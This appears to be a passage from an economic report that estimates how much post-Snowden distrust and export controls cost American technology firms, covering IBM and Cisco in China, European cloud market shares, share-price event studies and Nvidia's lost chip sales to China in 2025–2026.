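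### What Chinese newspapers wrote about technology

The best evidence that the disclosures changed Chinese officials' thinking comes from *Driven to Self-Reliance* (Tan, Dallas and colleagues, 2025). Because China's official newspapers belong to different parts of the state and the Communist Party, the study used them to track what officials wanted to emphasise.

The researchers collected newspaper articles published between 2005 and 2021 with "innovation", "technology" or "science and technology" in the title. The articles came from more than 650 newspapers. The researchers describe the collection as over half a million articles, but their own count is 482,220. A research assistant read technology coverage in the People's Daily to identify important terms, which the researchers grouped into themes. The security theme consists of "information security", "network security" and "data sovereignty",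 and the decoupling theme includes "self-reliance" and "chokepoint". The researchers measured how common each theme was each month.

The Snowden disclosures led officials to talk more about security. Security terms became much more common after June 2013 and stayed that way. Before then, they had appeared mostly in specialist security newspapers, but afterwards they spread to general, economic and technology papers. The decoupling terms, which reflect talk of self-reliance, rose sharply only in April 2018, in response to the United States cutting off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from American chips.

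Tan and colleagues considered whether China's change of leadership could explain the shift. Xi Jinping took power in late 2012, but the newspapers did not change their emphasis until the summer of 2013. In March 2013 he was still urging more exchange with foreign scientists. He began to speak regularly about information security only in August, when he cited PRISM. The number of high-level laws and policy documents that mention network security also rose after the disclosures. In February 2014 the government set up a central group on network security, with Xi as chairman.

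The study measures what officials wrote, and purchases may not have followed. State newspapers might also have used the disclosures to justify a policy that Beijing already wanted, which would have produced the same rise in security terms. Tan and colleagues partly answer this objection by noting that newspapers for Party officials and soldiers made the same arguments as those for the public. A government that only wanted an excuse to give foreigners would have had less need to persuade its own officials. The closest link to purchasing is a July 2013 article in a newspaper under the finance ministry, which predicted that PRISM would become "a landmark event in government procurement".

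### Did the disclosures cause the losses or bring them forward?

On one reading, American companies lost sales in China because of the disclosures. IBM's revenue there was growing by 19 percent in late 2012, when the de-IOE campaign was three years old, and fell by 22 percent a year later. A slow campaign can't easily explain that sudden reversal. Tan and colleagues found that ministries had long disagreed about foreign technology, with the commerce and foreign ministries favouring openness. They argue that the disclosures helped the leadership settle the dispute. Without the disclosures, the ministries favouring openness might have kept winning for years.

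Barrett argues that the spying disputes "accelerated rather than instigated" the campaign. He points out that the goal, the Chinese suppliers and the security argument all existed before 2013, and concludes that the government would use any pretext for plans it already had. Without Snowden's leaks, the dispute over Huawei or the charges of May 2014 might have served as the pretext instead.

An example shows how much the choice matters. IBM's hardware sales in China were worth roughly $2 billion a year, or 40 percent of its business there. Suppose, using an invented schedule, that de-IOE would have cut those sales by a tenth of that amount every year from 2014, and that the disclosures brought each cut forward by a year.

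| IBM's hardware sales in China | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement at all | $2.0bn | $2.0bn | $2.0bn | $6.0bn |
| Replacement as planned | $1.8bn | $1.6bn | $1.4bn | $4.8bn |
| Replacement a year early | $1.6bn | $1.4bn | $1.2bn | $4.2bn |

If the disclosures caused the whole campaign, they cost IBM $1.8 billion over the three years. If they only sped it up, they cost IBM $0.6 billion, and the loss they caused ends at the point when Chinese servers would have replaced the last of IBM's anyway. Comparing IBM's sales with those of 2013 would give $1.8 billion in both cases.

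Barrett's reading fits the evidence on servers better, because banks were already testing Chinese machines before June 2013. The speed of IBM's fall is the best argument against it, but the pause before the reform plan and unusually strong sales in 2012 partly explain that speed. The evidence is less clear for Cisco and Microsoft. Cisco's chief financial officer, Frank Calderoni, said it was difficult to separate politics from the economy in the company's results, according to BusinessTech's *US spying fallout hits tech companies*.

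Losses also depended on whether Chinese buyers had an alternative. Experts told BusinessTech that Cisco was the most vulnerable American company because it competed with Huawei and ZTE, while Chinese companies were weaker in semiconductors and database software. Barrett expected IBM to keep its leading position for the time being because nobody in China could match its most advanced servers. This pattern is consistent with both buyers' distrust of American products and a government effort to replace them, since both require a substitute. It suggests that distrust alone cost American firms little in markets where China had no good alternative.

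## What do market shares, exports and share prices show?

Company accounts and ITIF's 2015 list contain only the losses that somebody noticed. If a Bavarian manufacturer quietly signed with a French hosting company instead of Amazon, neither would show it, but American firms' share of the European market would be slightly lower. Market-wide data could therefore reveal a large loss that doesn't appear in individual cases.

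Market shares, exports and share prices don't reveal a loss from distrust. The leading American cloud providers gained share in Europe after 2013, and shares in companies named in NSA stories fell by about half a percent on average, then recovered a little the next day. But these measures are too coarse to rule out American firms having lost several billion dollars a year.

### Share prices after NSA stories

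A share price depends on the profits investors expect for years ahead, so it should fall soon after they learn that customers will leave. Suppose a company makes half its sales abroad, and news convinces investors that it will permanently lose a tenth of its foreign sales. If profits fall in proportion to sales, its shares should drop by about 5 percent within days.

Sinanaj, Cziesla and colleagues (2015), in *NSA Revelations of Privacy Breaches*, looked for such drops. They searched five newspapers for stories from 5 June 2013 to 31 March 2014 that linked a listed company to government surveillance. After removing cases where other important company news came out at the same time, they had 27 events at 24 companies, and 18 of the events involved American companies.

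For each event, the researchers used the previous 150 trading days to estimate how the share normally moved with its market index. The abnormal return is the part of a price move that the index does not explain. If a share usually moves 1.2 percent for every 1 percent move in the index, and it falls 2 percent on a day when the index falls 1 percent, its abnormal return is −0.8 percent. They added up these returns from the day before each story to the day after and averaged the totals across the 27 events.

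| Period | Average abnormal return | Events with a negative return | Probability of so large a fall by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day before the story | −0.25% | 17 of 27 | 16% |
| Day before and day of the story | −0.52% | 16 of 27 | 4% |
| Day before to day after | −0.40% | 13 of 27 | 17% |

They concluded that the stories had hurt the companies' market value, but only the middle row supports this. The probabilities also come from a test for falls only, and testing for rises as well would double the 4 percent.

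The study is more useful for ruling out a large effect. Its figures for the full three days imply that the true average was between a 1.3 percent fall and a 0.5 percent rise. For a company with half its sales abroad, a 1.3 percent fall would mean investors expected it to permanently lose less than 3 percent of its foreign sales.

Even that range is probably too narrow. The 27 events fall on only 12 dates, and six of the events fall on 30 December 2013, after Der Spiegel's report on the NSA catalogue. Technology shares tend to move together, so six companies on one day provide much less evidence than six separate days would. The sample also includes Huawei, whose shares do not trade on any exchange, so it is unclear what price the researchers used. The study treats 6 June as the day of the event for five companies, but the first PRISM stories came out that evening in New York, after trading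 had closed. Any reaction would have come the next day, when the average return across the whole sample was positive.

Share prices are also weak evidence about later sales, because they reflect investors' guesses. In June 2013 investors knew no more than ITIF did about how many customers would leave. Some companies in the sample, such as the Brazilian oil company Petrobras, were victims of surveillance and had no obvious reason to lose customers. The sample also ends before the photographs of intercepted Cisco routers appeared in May 2014.

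### American providers' share of the cloud market

Castro expected American firms to hold 55 to 65 percent of the non-US cloud market in 2016, compared with 75 percent if the disclosures had not happened. A loss that large should show up as a steep fall in market share over two or three years. No published data series covers exactly the market he defined, which included advertising, but several cover part of it.

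The best figures for 2013 come from *Uptake of Cloud in Europe* (Bradshaw, Cattaneo and colleagues, 2015), a study by the market research firm IDC for the European Commission. It found that 17 of the 25 largest public cloud vendors in Europe were American and took 83 percent of the group's revenue. This does not confirm the 85 percent that Castro assumed for 2014, because the 25 vendors together held only about 41 percent of the market. The 17 American firms therefore held 34 percent of it. American firms took 61 percent of the revenue of the next 75 vendors. If they took the same share of revenue among all the smaller vendors, their total share of the market was about 70 percent.

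Castro's starting point of 85 percent was therefore probably too high, at least for Europe and with advertising excluded. Comparing it with a later measurement of 70 percent would suggest a 15-point loss that never happened.

Later figures cover cloud infrastructure, meaning rented computing power, storage and software platforms, but not finished applications such as Salesforce's. CIO reported IDC's figures for Western Europe in 2016. The main source for a longer period is Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025), which also counts private servers that a provider hosts for a single customer. Worldwide figures come from Synergy's *The Big Four Cloud Providers are Leaving the Rest of the Market* (2015) and *Cloud Market Share Trends*.

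| Providers | Area | Earlier share | Later share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Microsoft, Google, IBM | Western Europe | about 30% | 40% (2015) | CIO |
| All non-European providers | Europe | 71% (2017) | about 85% (2024) | Synergy Research Group |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Google, IBM | World | 41% (mid-2013) | 54% (mid-2015) | Synergy Research Group |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Google | World | 61% (third quarter of 2023) | 63% (third quarter of 2025) | Synergy Research Group |

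The 71 percent for 2017 is the closest available match to Castro's forecast for 2016. It includes a few Asian providers, so the American share was slightly lower. An earlier edition, Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers Continue to Grow but Still Lose Market Share* (2022), implies 73 percent, so the firm's estimates can change by a couple of points between editions. Castro forecast 75 percent without the disclosures and 55 or 65 percent with them. The 73 percent is much closer to the forecast without the disclosures, but the 71 percent is only slightly closer to it.

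If the American share would have been 75 percent without the disclosures, a gap of two to four points in his $113.9 billion market would be worth $2.3 billion to $4.6 billion in 2016. His low case for that year was $11.4 billion. But the 75 percent figure is doubtful because it assumed that foreign rivals would catch up. In Europe they fell further behind, from 29 percent of the market in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022. Without the disclosures, the American share might already have been 80 percent in 2017, which would make the gap about nine points.

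Worldwide shares are even less informative because they include the American market. IDC estimated that US customers accounted for almost 68 percent of spending on rented computing power and storage in 2013. If American providers had lost ten points of share outside the United States, their worldwide share would have fallen by only about three points. The four leaders gained thirteen points in two years, so a three-point loss would have been easy to miss.

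The leaders' gains overstate those of American firms as a whole, because some of the smaller providers they took business from were presumably American. According to Synergy Research Group's *Microsoft, Google and IBM Public Cloud Surge* (2017), those three companies together had 23 percent of the worldwide market for public infrastructure and platforms in late 2016, and Amazon had over 40 percent. They were growing at the expense of smaller providers.

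### How a growing business can still lose sales

IDC had asked European businesses about the disclosures and found them much more reluctant to deal with vendors that stored their data in the United States. Bradshaw and colleagues nevertheless concluded that surveillance had had "at the most only a dampening effect on growth", because American and European providers' revenues were both still rising. But that doesn't show how much faster revenues would have grown without the disclosures.

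Market share also leaves out customers who stayed away from the cloud altogether. Suppose American firms would have sold $70 million of cloud services in a $100 million market, but customers who would have spent $10 million of that decide to keep their own servers. American sales fall by 14 percent, while the American share falls only from 70 to 67 percent because the market shrinks too. If customers become equally wary of every provider, the share doesn't change.

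Something like this may have happened in Germany. The Atlantic Council's *Into the Clouds* (2016) lists policymakers' ambivalence after Snowden about the American role in cloud computing as one reason few small German firms used the cloud. It also lists legal uncertainty and managers' lack of knowledge, and it doesn't rank the reasons.

Customers could also choose a private cloud, in which a provider runs a system for one client. IDC counted this separately from the public cloud, and European vendors had a much larger share of it, at slightly under half of revenue. T-Systems, part of Deutsche Telekom, was the largest provider. IDC expected the share of public bodies using private clouds to rise from 28 percent in 2013 to 50 percent in 2015. Cost and existing contracts explain some of that growth, but a ministry that moved to a T-Systems private cloud because of the NSA would not have appeared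 in the public cloud figures.

American firms also spent money to keep their customers. IAPP's *US cloud services seeing major growth in Europe*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says they built more than a dozen data centres in Europe over a couple of years, which helped convince businesses that their data was safe. They would have built some of these anyway to serve a growing market, but the rest were a cost of distrust that market share figures don't include.

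### Has renewed talk of leaving moved spending?

European governments have recently talked a lot about depending less on American cloud providers. On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, which would add sovereignty conditions to public purchasing. Vendors now sell "sovereign cloud" services, which are meant to keep data and operations under local control.

Gartner (2026) forecast in February that such projects would shift 20 percent of current workloads from global to local providers. If Amazon, Microsoft and Google lost a fifth of their 70 percent share in Europe to local firms, the European providers' share would rise from 15 to 29 percent. The European providers' share stayed at about 15 percent from 2022 through the first half of 2025.

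That still seems to be the latest measurement. Copenhagen Economics' *Cloud Computing Sector in Europe* (2026) relied on it in June and took the stable share to mean that European providers were growing about as fast as the market. By the report's own figures, the market grew by 25 percent a year from 2022 to 2025, but of the five established European providers with published growth rates, only SAP grew faster, at 29 percent. The others grew by 11 to 19 percent. These rates cover worldwide sales, and SAP mostly sells applications, which Synergy seems to leave out. Amazon, whose cloud business commissioned the report, also benefits if regulators believe that its European rivals are thriving.

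Public spending has shifted slightly towards sovereign cloud services. The European Commission awarded a sovereign cloud contract worth up to €180 million over six years to four suppliers, one of them a partnership that uses a joint venture between Thales and Google Cloud. That is at most €30 million a year, or about 0.05 percent of a market worth €61 billion in 2024.

Gartner forecast that European spending on sovereign cloud infrastructure would rise from $6.9 billion in 2025 to $12.6 billion in 2026 and $23.1 billion in 2027. It also expected 80 percent of sovereign cloud spending worldwide to come from new systems or from old ones that had not yet moved to the cloud, so most of the money would not come out of American providers' current revenue. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle sell sovereign versions of their own services and would receive some of this spending.

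The American companies have kept expanding. S&P Global's *Hyperscalers continue global data center expansion despite geopolitical tensions* (2026) found that six large providers, five of them American, increased their number of cloud regions by 7 percent in 2025, almost double the pace of 2024. Opposition from citizens and governments stalled some projects in Europe and Latin America. Companies build data centres because they expect to fill them, but they would have planned many of these before the latest political dispute.

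### Exports and the value of free data flows

If foreigners bought fewer American computer services after 2013, US exports should have grown more slowly. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis put digital trade between the United States and the European Union at $264 billion in 2020, a total that covers far more than cloud computing. Forrester's estimate of about $500 million in lost cloud sales over three years averages less than 0.1 percent of that total a year, too little to detect in trade statistics.

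A larger loss might be visible, but exports would measure it poorly. When Amazon's European subsidiary sells storage in Frankfurt to a German bank, the sale counts as the subsidiary's revenue in Europe. American exports include only what the subsidiary pays for services from the United States. If distrust led a customer to move its data from Virginia to Frankfurt, measured exports could therefore fall even though Amazon kept the customer. Growth in exports wouldn't show whether distrust reduced sales either, for the same reason that growth in revenue doesn't.

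Trade data are more useful for estimating the value of moving data freely. The European Union can issue an adequacy decision, which declares that a country protects personal data well enough for companies to send it there without special contracts. Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Trade, Data Protection and EU Adequacy Decisions*, estimated the effect of these decisions with a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from their size and the costs of trading, such as distance. They used data up to 2018 and controlled for trade agreements with rules on digital trade. Countries with an adequacy decision had 6 to 14 percent more digital trade, depending on which goods and services the researchers counted.

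Castro's estimates are large by this standard. His low case is a loss of 10 percent of the foreign sales that, without the disclosures, he expected American providers to make over the three years. His high case is a loss of 16 percent. In effect, he assumed that distrust would do about as much damage as losing an adequacy decision, or more.

The two American arrangements, Safe Harbor and its successor Privacy Shield, account for most of the gain that Ferracane and colleagues found. The result is therefore relevant here but fragile, because it depends heavily on one trading relationship. Safe Harbor began in 2000, when internet trade was growing quickly for many other reasons. The arrangements covered only companies that signed up, about 4,500 under Safe Harbor.

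Europe's highest court struck down Safe Harbor in October 2015 because the agreement did not sufficiently limit American authorities' access to Europeans' data. Privacy Shield replaced it in August 2016. In between, companies could still send data under standard contracts, which cost more to set up, so the court's decision may have cost them less than the 6 to 14 percent.

### A comparison that would isolate the effect

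The best available design would compare American and non-American vendors in the same country before and after June 2013. Both groups face the same economy and growth in demand for cloud services, so those influences largely cancel out.

Suppose American providers' sales in Germany were growing by 50 percent a year before the disclosures and grew by 40 percent in the year after, while European providers' growth there slowed from 40 to 38 percent. If the American firms had slowed by only two percentage points, like the European ones, they would have grown by 48 percent. On starting sales of $100 million, the difference is $8 million in lost sales.

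This estimate would still be too high if the customers who left American firms went to European ones. Suppose European firms also started with $100 million in sales and gained $4 million from these customers, without whom they would have grown by 34 percent. American firms would then have grown by 44 percent without the disclosures, so their true loss is $4 million. Researchers could avoid this double counting by comparing American firms' growth in Germany with their growth in a country where buyers had less reason to object to the NSA, such as Britain. They would also need several years of data from before June 2013 to check that the gap between the two growth rates had been steady. Ferracane and colleagues ran a similar check and found no unusual rise in trade before countries received adequacy decisions.

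China would be a bad place for this test. De-IOE (the Chinese campaign to replace IBM, Oracle and EMC products) and the US hacking charges against Chinese military officers in May 2014 also affected American vendors more than others, so their effects would be mistaken for effects of the disclosures.

ITIF, Forrester and IDC did not make this comparison. Sinanaj and colleagues recommended a similar one for share prices, with unaffected competitors as a control group.

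IDC's figures for 2013 allow a crude comparison of American and EU firms' growth in Europe. Bradshaw and colleagues list the European market share of each of the 25 largest vendors and its growth since 2012. Weighted by sales, the 17 American firms grew by an average of 166 percent and the seven EU firms by 242 percent. Those rates look implausibly high, since they mean that Amazon's European sales tripled in a year, but an error that affected every firm equally would matter less for the comparison. The American firms' 2013 sales were 22 percent lower than they would have been if they had grown as fast as the EU firms.

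Nearly all of that gap comes from SAP, which grew by 576 percent after it changed its cloud strategy. Without SAP, the EU firms grew by 181 percent, and the American shortfall drops to about 5 percent. The disclosures came almost halfway through 2013, and IDC had only recently begun tracking public cloud vendors, so its list can't be used to tell whether European firms were already growing faster before June.

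## How much has distrust, as opposed to export controls, cost Nvidia in China?

Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used to train AI systems, has sold few of them in China since April 2025. Its case resembles Cisco's in that a Chinese regulator accused it of hiding backdoors in its hardware. It is easier to analyse than Cisco's because the US government banned the sales in some months and allowed them in others, and distrust can't have cost Nvidia a sale that the government had already blocked.

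In the first quarter after Washington allowed sales to China again, Nvidia sold $1.9 billion to $4.9 billion less there than it had said it could. Over the five quarters to October 2026, the shortfall was perhaps $7 billion to $22 billion. Distrust of the chips could explain none, some or all of the shortfall, but most of the evidence points to China's wish to build up its own chipmakers and its fear that Washington would cut off supply again.

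### The H20, from April 2025

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip in its Hopper family, to comply with those rules. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20, which stopped shipments. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of Hopper chips to China in the quarter to April 2025 (Nvidia (2026)).

Nvidia also took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for H20 stock and supplies it had ordered and could no longer use. Adding this charge to lost sales would count the same chips twice, as unsold stock and as missing revenue. Nvidia (2025) reported that in the next quarter it sold no H20s to customers in China and about $650 million of them to a customer elsewhere. That sale let it reverse $180 million of the charge. Fortune (2025) described the $180 million as added revenue, but the revenue from the sale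 was $650 million.

Washington then reversed its position. Officials began reviewing licence applications in late July 2025 and soon approved some Chinese customers. The Trump administration also wanted 15 percent of the proceeds. When Nvidia reported its results on 27 August, the administration had not published a rule requiring that payment, and Nvidia had shipped nothing under the licences (Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025)).

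On 31 July, while Washington was reopening the market, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. It pointed to proposals by American lawmakers to require location verification in exported chips, but published no evidence that the H20 had such a function. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors. In a blog post a few days later, it said they also have no kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, and argued that adding one would help hackers.

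Bloomberg reported in August that Chinese officials had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large internet companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Beijing announced neither instruction as a policy, so the reasons it gave companies are known only secondhand.

Nvidia told investors in August that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if the geopolitical problems eased, according to VectorShift's summary of the call. The problems did not ease, and Nvidia's annual report (2026) put its total revenue under the August licences at about $60 million.

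### The H200, from December 2025

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much faster Hopper chip. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, began reviewing each licence application for such sales instead of presuming it would refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Exports to China could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers, buyers had to screen their own customers, and every chip had to pass through the United States for independent testing. The chips incurred a 25 percent tariff when they entered the country.

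Licences for "small amounts" followed in February, but by late April Nvidia had earned nothing from them and did not know whether China would let any chips in. In its filing for the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported that its H200 sales "were restricted by the PRC government", that it had shipped only a fraction of what the licences allowed, and that it had taken a further $0.4 billion charge for surplus stock and orders. Shipments to China came to less than 1 percent of data-centre revenue, or under $0.9 billion. In July 2026 a US official also described H200 exports to China as "minimal".

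Nvidia could not get its customers to pay any of the tariff. If the tariff applied to the full sale price, it would have cost up to $600 million on Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales the next quarter. This cost came from Washington's conditions and does not show up as a lost sale.

On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) in August, Colette Kress, then chief financial officer, said the company's forecast included no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China. The forecast proved too cautious, as Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips there in the three months to 25 October. That was 2 percent of the $115.8 billion in total revenue it reported.

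On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, said Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips to China* put the decision in the context of increased scrutiny of the company's Chinese business after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over his personal conduct. Dilin Wu, a strategist at the broker Pepperstone, thought Nvidia was trying to reassure regulators. The board also set up a committee on national security and export compliance on 17 November.

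A day earlier, the US government had restricted sales of advanced chips to foreign data centres that could give Chinese companies remote access to them, according to *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026). If Nvidia stopped the shipments to satisfy American officials, sales lost after November 2026 are a cost of American policy, even though the licences still allowed them.

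### Nvidia's China revenue by quarter

Nvidia's published revenue from China covers every product, including graphics cards for games. The table shows it alongside sales of the data-centre Hopper chips, which were the subject of the dispute. Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January. Subtracting the earlier quarters from the annual figures in its *Segment Information* (2026) gives only a combined figure for the two quarters to January 2026.

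| Quarter ending | All revenue from China | Hopper chips sold to China | Main limit on Hopper sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $9.7bn | $4.6bn | Washington, from April |
| July 2025 | $4.0bn | none | Washington |
| October 2025 and January 2026, combined | $6.0bn | about $0.06bn | Beijing or buyers |
| April 2026 | $4.6bn | none | Washington until February, then Beijing |
| July 2026 | $7.9bn | under $0.9bn | Beijing |
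| October 2026 | – | $2.4bn | Beijing |

The last row has no total because Nvidia gives regional revenue in its regulatory filings and not in its results announcements.

The H20 accounts for $4.6 billion, or about four fifths, of the $5.7 billion fall between the first two rows, and Washington caused that part entirely.

The later figures are harder to interpret. Nvidia's quarterly revenue from China doubled between July 2025 and July 2026, to $7.9 billion, although it was selling almost no data-centre chips there. At least $7.0 billion of that came from something other than licensed Hopper chips. Graphics cards and car chips are unlikely to account for it, because Nvidia's worldwide revenue outside data centres was only $7.2 billion that quarter.

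The explanation is probably that Nvidia assigns revenue to the country where its direct customer has its headquarters, regardless of where the chips go. If a Chinese internet company bought servers for a data centre in Malaysia, the revenue would count towards China's total. So would sales to a server maker such as Hong Kong-based Lenovo, even if it sold the finished machines to a bank in Ohio. The total is therefore a bad measure of sales to China. A newspaper that used it in August 2026 could have reported a strong recovery while Beijing was turning away most of the licensed chips.

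The annual figures show the same change more gradually. Nvidia's revenue from China was $25.0 billion in the year to January 2025, or 19 percent of its total, and $19.7 billion in the following year, or 9 percent. In the first half of the current year, China's share was 7 percent.

### Sales lost while Washington allowed them

To estimate the shortfall in the periods when Washington allowed sales, we need to know what Nvidia would have sold if neither Beijing nor the buyers had resisted. The best evidence is Nvidia's forecast of $2 billion to $5 billion, but it covers only one quarter and one chip. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion in early 2025, near the top of that range, even though Washington cut that quarter's sales short.

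The table applies these figures first to the quarter Nvidia was forecasting, then to all five quarters from August 2025 to October 2026. Actual sales over those quarters were at most about $3.3 billion.

| Assumed sales per quarter | Shortfall, Aug – Oct 2025 | Shortfall, Aug 2025 – Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $2bn (low end of Nvidia's forecast) | $1.9bn | about $7bn |
| $4.6bn (actual sales, Feb – Apr 2025) | $4.5bn | about $20bn |
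| $5bn (high end of Nvidia's forecast) | $4.9bn | about $22bn |

The first column of results is much more reliable than the second. Nvidia already had licences when it made the forecast for that quarter, and it had reason to be careful because investors would judge it on the outcome. Extending the same figures to 2026 assumes that the H200 would have sold about as much as the H20. The H200 is the better chip, but its licences covered only small amounts. If they would have allowed just $1 billion a quarter in 2026, most of that year's part of the five-quarter shortfall would be a cost of American controls, not distrust.

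There is one rough independent check. According to Financial Express, Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China. At an assumed $25,000 each, they would be worth $15 billion, which is within the five-quarter range. But Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the two quarters to October amount to only about 130,000 chips at that price. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the 600,000 as sold, or the figure is too high, or the chips reached Hong Kong some other way.

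Dividing the loss by period also understates Washington's share of it. On the $4.6 billion baseline, Nvidia lost $4.6 billion in the quarter that Washington blocked entirely and $20 billion in the quarters with licences, which makes Beijing look responsible for four fifths of the loss. But throughout that time Washington forbade sales of Blackwell and Rubin, the newer chips that make up most of Nvidia's business. Chinese customers were turning down an old product, and some of them might have bought a current one.

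If China had kept its 19 percent share of Nvidia's revenue, it would have brought in about $39 billion in the six months to July 2026. It actually brought in $12.4 billion. The $27 billion gap suggests how large the missing business could be, and it includes the effects of both governments' restrictions and of any distrust. On the high forecast, licensed Hopper chips would account for at most $10 billion of it. The 19 percent share is a low starting point, because export controls were already in force in the year it comes from.

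Nvidia did not lose all this money, because it could sell many of the same chips to other customers. It expects demand to exceed supply until at least January 2028. Kress said in November that demand for Rubin was so far ahead of supply that the new rules on foreign data centres would not affect revenue. The investment bank Jefferies had forecast that those rules might remove $44 billion to $62 billion of data-centre revenue next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), which relied on a TechCrunch report. The two claims are compatible if Jefferies counted the customers Nvidia would lose and Kress also counted those waiting to replace them. Cisco had no such queue in 2013, so each router that China did not buy was a lost sale.

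### How much of the shortfall was distrust?

Beijing or Chinese buyers could have had at least three reasons to hold back, and only one resembles the reaction to Snowden.

Chinese officials may have feared a hidden function in the chip. The regulator raised that concern in July 2025, and the August reports are consistent with it because they singled out government work, where spying would matter most. The H200's route gave suspicious buyers another reason for concern. The licences now required every H200 to pass through a testing site in the United States before it reached China, and Greenwald had described NSA agents opening American exports in transit.

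Chinese buyers may have doubted that the supply would last. Washington allowed the H20, banned it, and allowed it again within about four months. A company that builds its software around a chip needs to know that it can buy more next year, so it would have had reason to look elsewhere even if it were certain that the chip contained nothing hidden. This is also distrust, but of American policy, and even a fully transparent chip would not remove it.

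The third reason is industrial policy. Reuters reported that Beijing restricted H200 imports while it encouraged technology companies to use domestic processors, much as it had promoted domestic servers since 2009.

Chinese buyers don't seem to have been very afraid of Nvidia's chips. The US approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 of the chips in the months before November 2026, and customers spent $2.4 billion in a single quarter once more chips got through. Washington would also have had little reason to stop foreign data centres from renting Nvidia's chips to Chinese companies if those companies did not want them. Renting a chip in Malaysia is a different risk from installing one in Shanghai, and a company might accept the first for work that isn't sensitive. But widespread fear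 of Nvidia's hardware should have reduced both.

Beijing's motives are harder to judge. If it were convinced that the chips contained kill switches, it would probably have kept them all out, but it let some in. Rationing makes more sense as a way to give domestic chipmakers room to grow while Chinese internet companies keep up with American rivals. The timing of the summons also looks convenient, because the H20 had been on sale in China since 2024 and the regulator raised the alarm only after Washington had agreed to let sales resume. But the American proposals for location verification were new in 2025, so the regulator did have a new reason to question Nvidia.

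Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told TechCrunch that China had largely refused deliveries of the H200 even before Nvidia stopped sending them. This confirms that China was blocking the chips, but not why.

The cost of distrust of the hardware therefore ranges from zero to $4.9 billion in the quarter that Nvidia forecast, and from zero to about $22 billion over the five quarters. The true figure is probably near the bottom of both ranges. If hidden functions accounted for a fifth of Beijing's resistance, the loss would be $0.4 billion to $1.0 billion for the quarter and $1.3 billion to $4.3 billion for the five quarters. The one-fifth share is an assumption, and no published evidence supports it over a tenth or a half. Even $22 billion is only 5 percent of the $419 billion that Nvidia earned worldwide over the five quarters.

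### What export controls cost American suppliers

The best measurement of the cost of export controls covers many companies besides Nvidia. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examines what happens to American firms when the Commerce Department puts one of their Chinese customers on a restricted list. The best known of these lists is the Entity List, which has included Huawei since May 2019. A firm generally needs a licence to sell to a listed customer, and the department usually refuses to grant one.

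The researchers matched the lists to a database of suppliers and customers and identified 156 American suppliers and 250 events between 2010 and 2022. Like Sinanaj and colleagues, they measured abnormal returns, but they used a longer window, from 10 trading days before each announcement to 20 days after, and better controls for which kinds of shares were rising or falling at the time.

Suppliers' shares fell 2.5 percent more than expected. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and all of them together lost $130 billion. The NSA stories had moved shares by about half a percent.

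The $130 billion is a fall in market value, so it can't be compared with Nvidia's $7 billion to $22 billion of missing sales. It also adds up declines over 12 years, and the average hides large differences in dollar losses, since a 2.5 percent fall costs Apple far more than it costs a small component maker. Other news could also have moved share prices during the window of 31 trading days. Many events could fall on the same day, as with the NSA stories, and some of the listings came during the trade war of 2018 and 2019. Crosignani and colleagues argue that tariffs can't explain their results because they compare similar firms in the same industry, but this argument applies better to their analysis of company accounts than to their analysis of share prices.

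The affected suppliers' accounts support the share-price evidence. The researchers compared these suppliers, from three years before each listing to three years after, with firms of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers. The affected suppliers' revenue, profitability, employment and bank borrowing all fell relative to those of the other firms.

Suppliers also withdrew further than the law required. They became 50 to 75 percent more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list, and they formed 60 to 68 percent fewer new relationships in China. The researchers suggest that the suppliers feared resale to listed companies or expected more controls. The suppliers found no replacement customers in the United States or in allied countries over the next three years. Nvidia's decision to stop shipping chips for which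 it held licences may be another case of a supplier withdrawing further than the law required.

The listed Chinese companies found new suppliers at home, and their existing suppliers from outside the United States earned more. Controls therefore push Chinese buyers towards domestic products even without distrust, and some of what looks like the effect of Beijing's industrial policy in Nvidia's figures may be a response to US export controls.

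The study is a limited guide to Nvidia's losses. It examines the listing of particular customers, whereas the rules that stopped the H20 apply to a type of chip, whoever buys it. Its share-price data also end in 2022, before most of the controls on AI chips took effect. Unlike most of the 156 suppliers, Nvidia has had enough demand elsewhere to replace the customers it lost.

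## What sales penalty might governance features in exported chips carry?

When China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025, location verification was only a proposal in Congress. By early December 2026 Congress was close to passing a law that could require it, and Nvidia had told foreign cloud companies that they must be able to show where their chips are.

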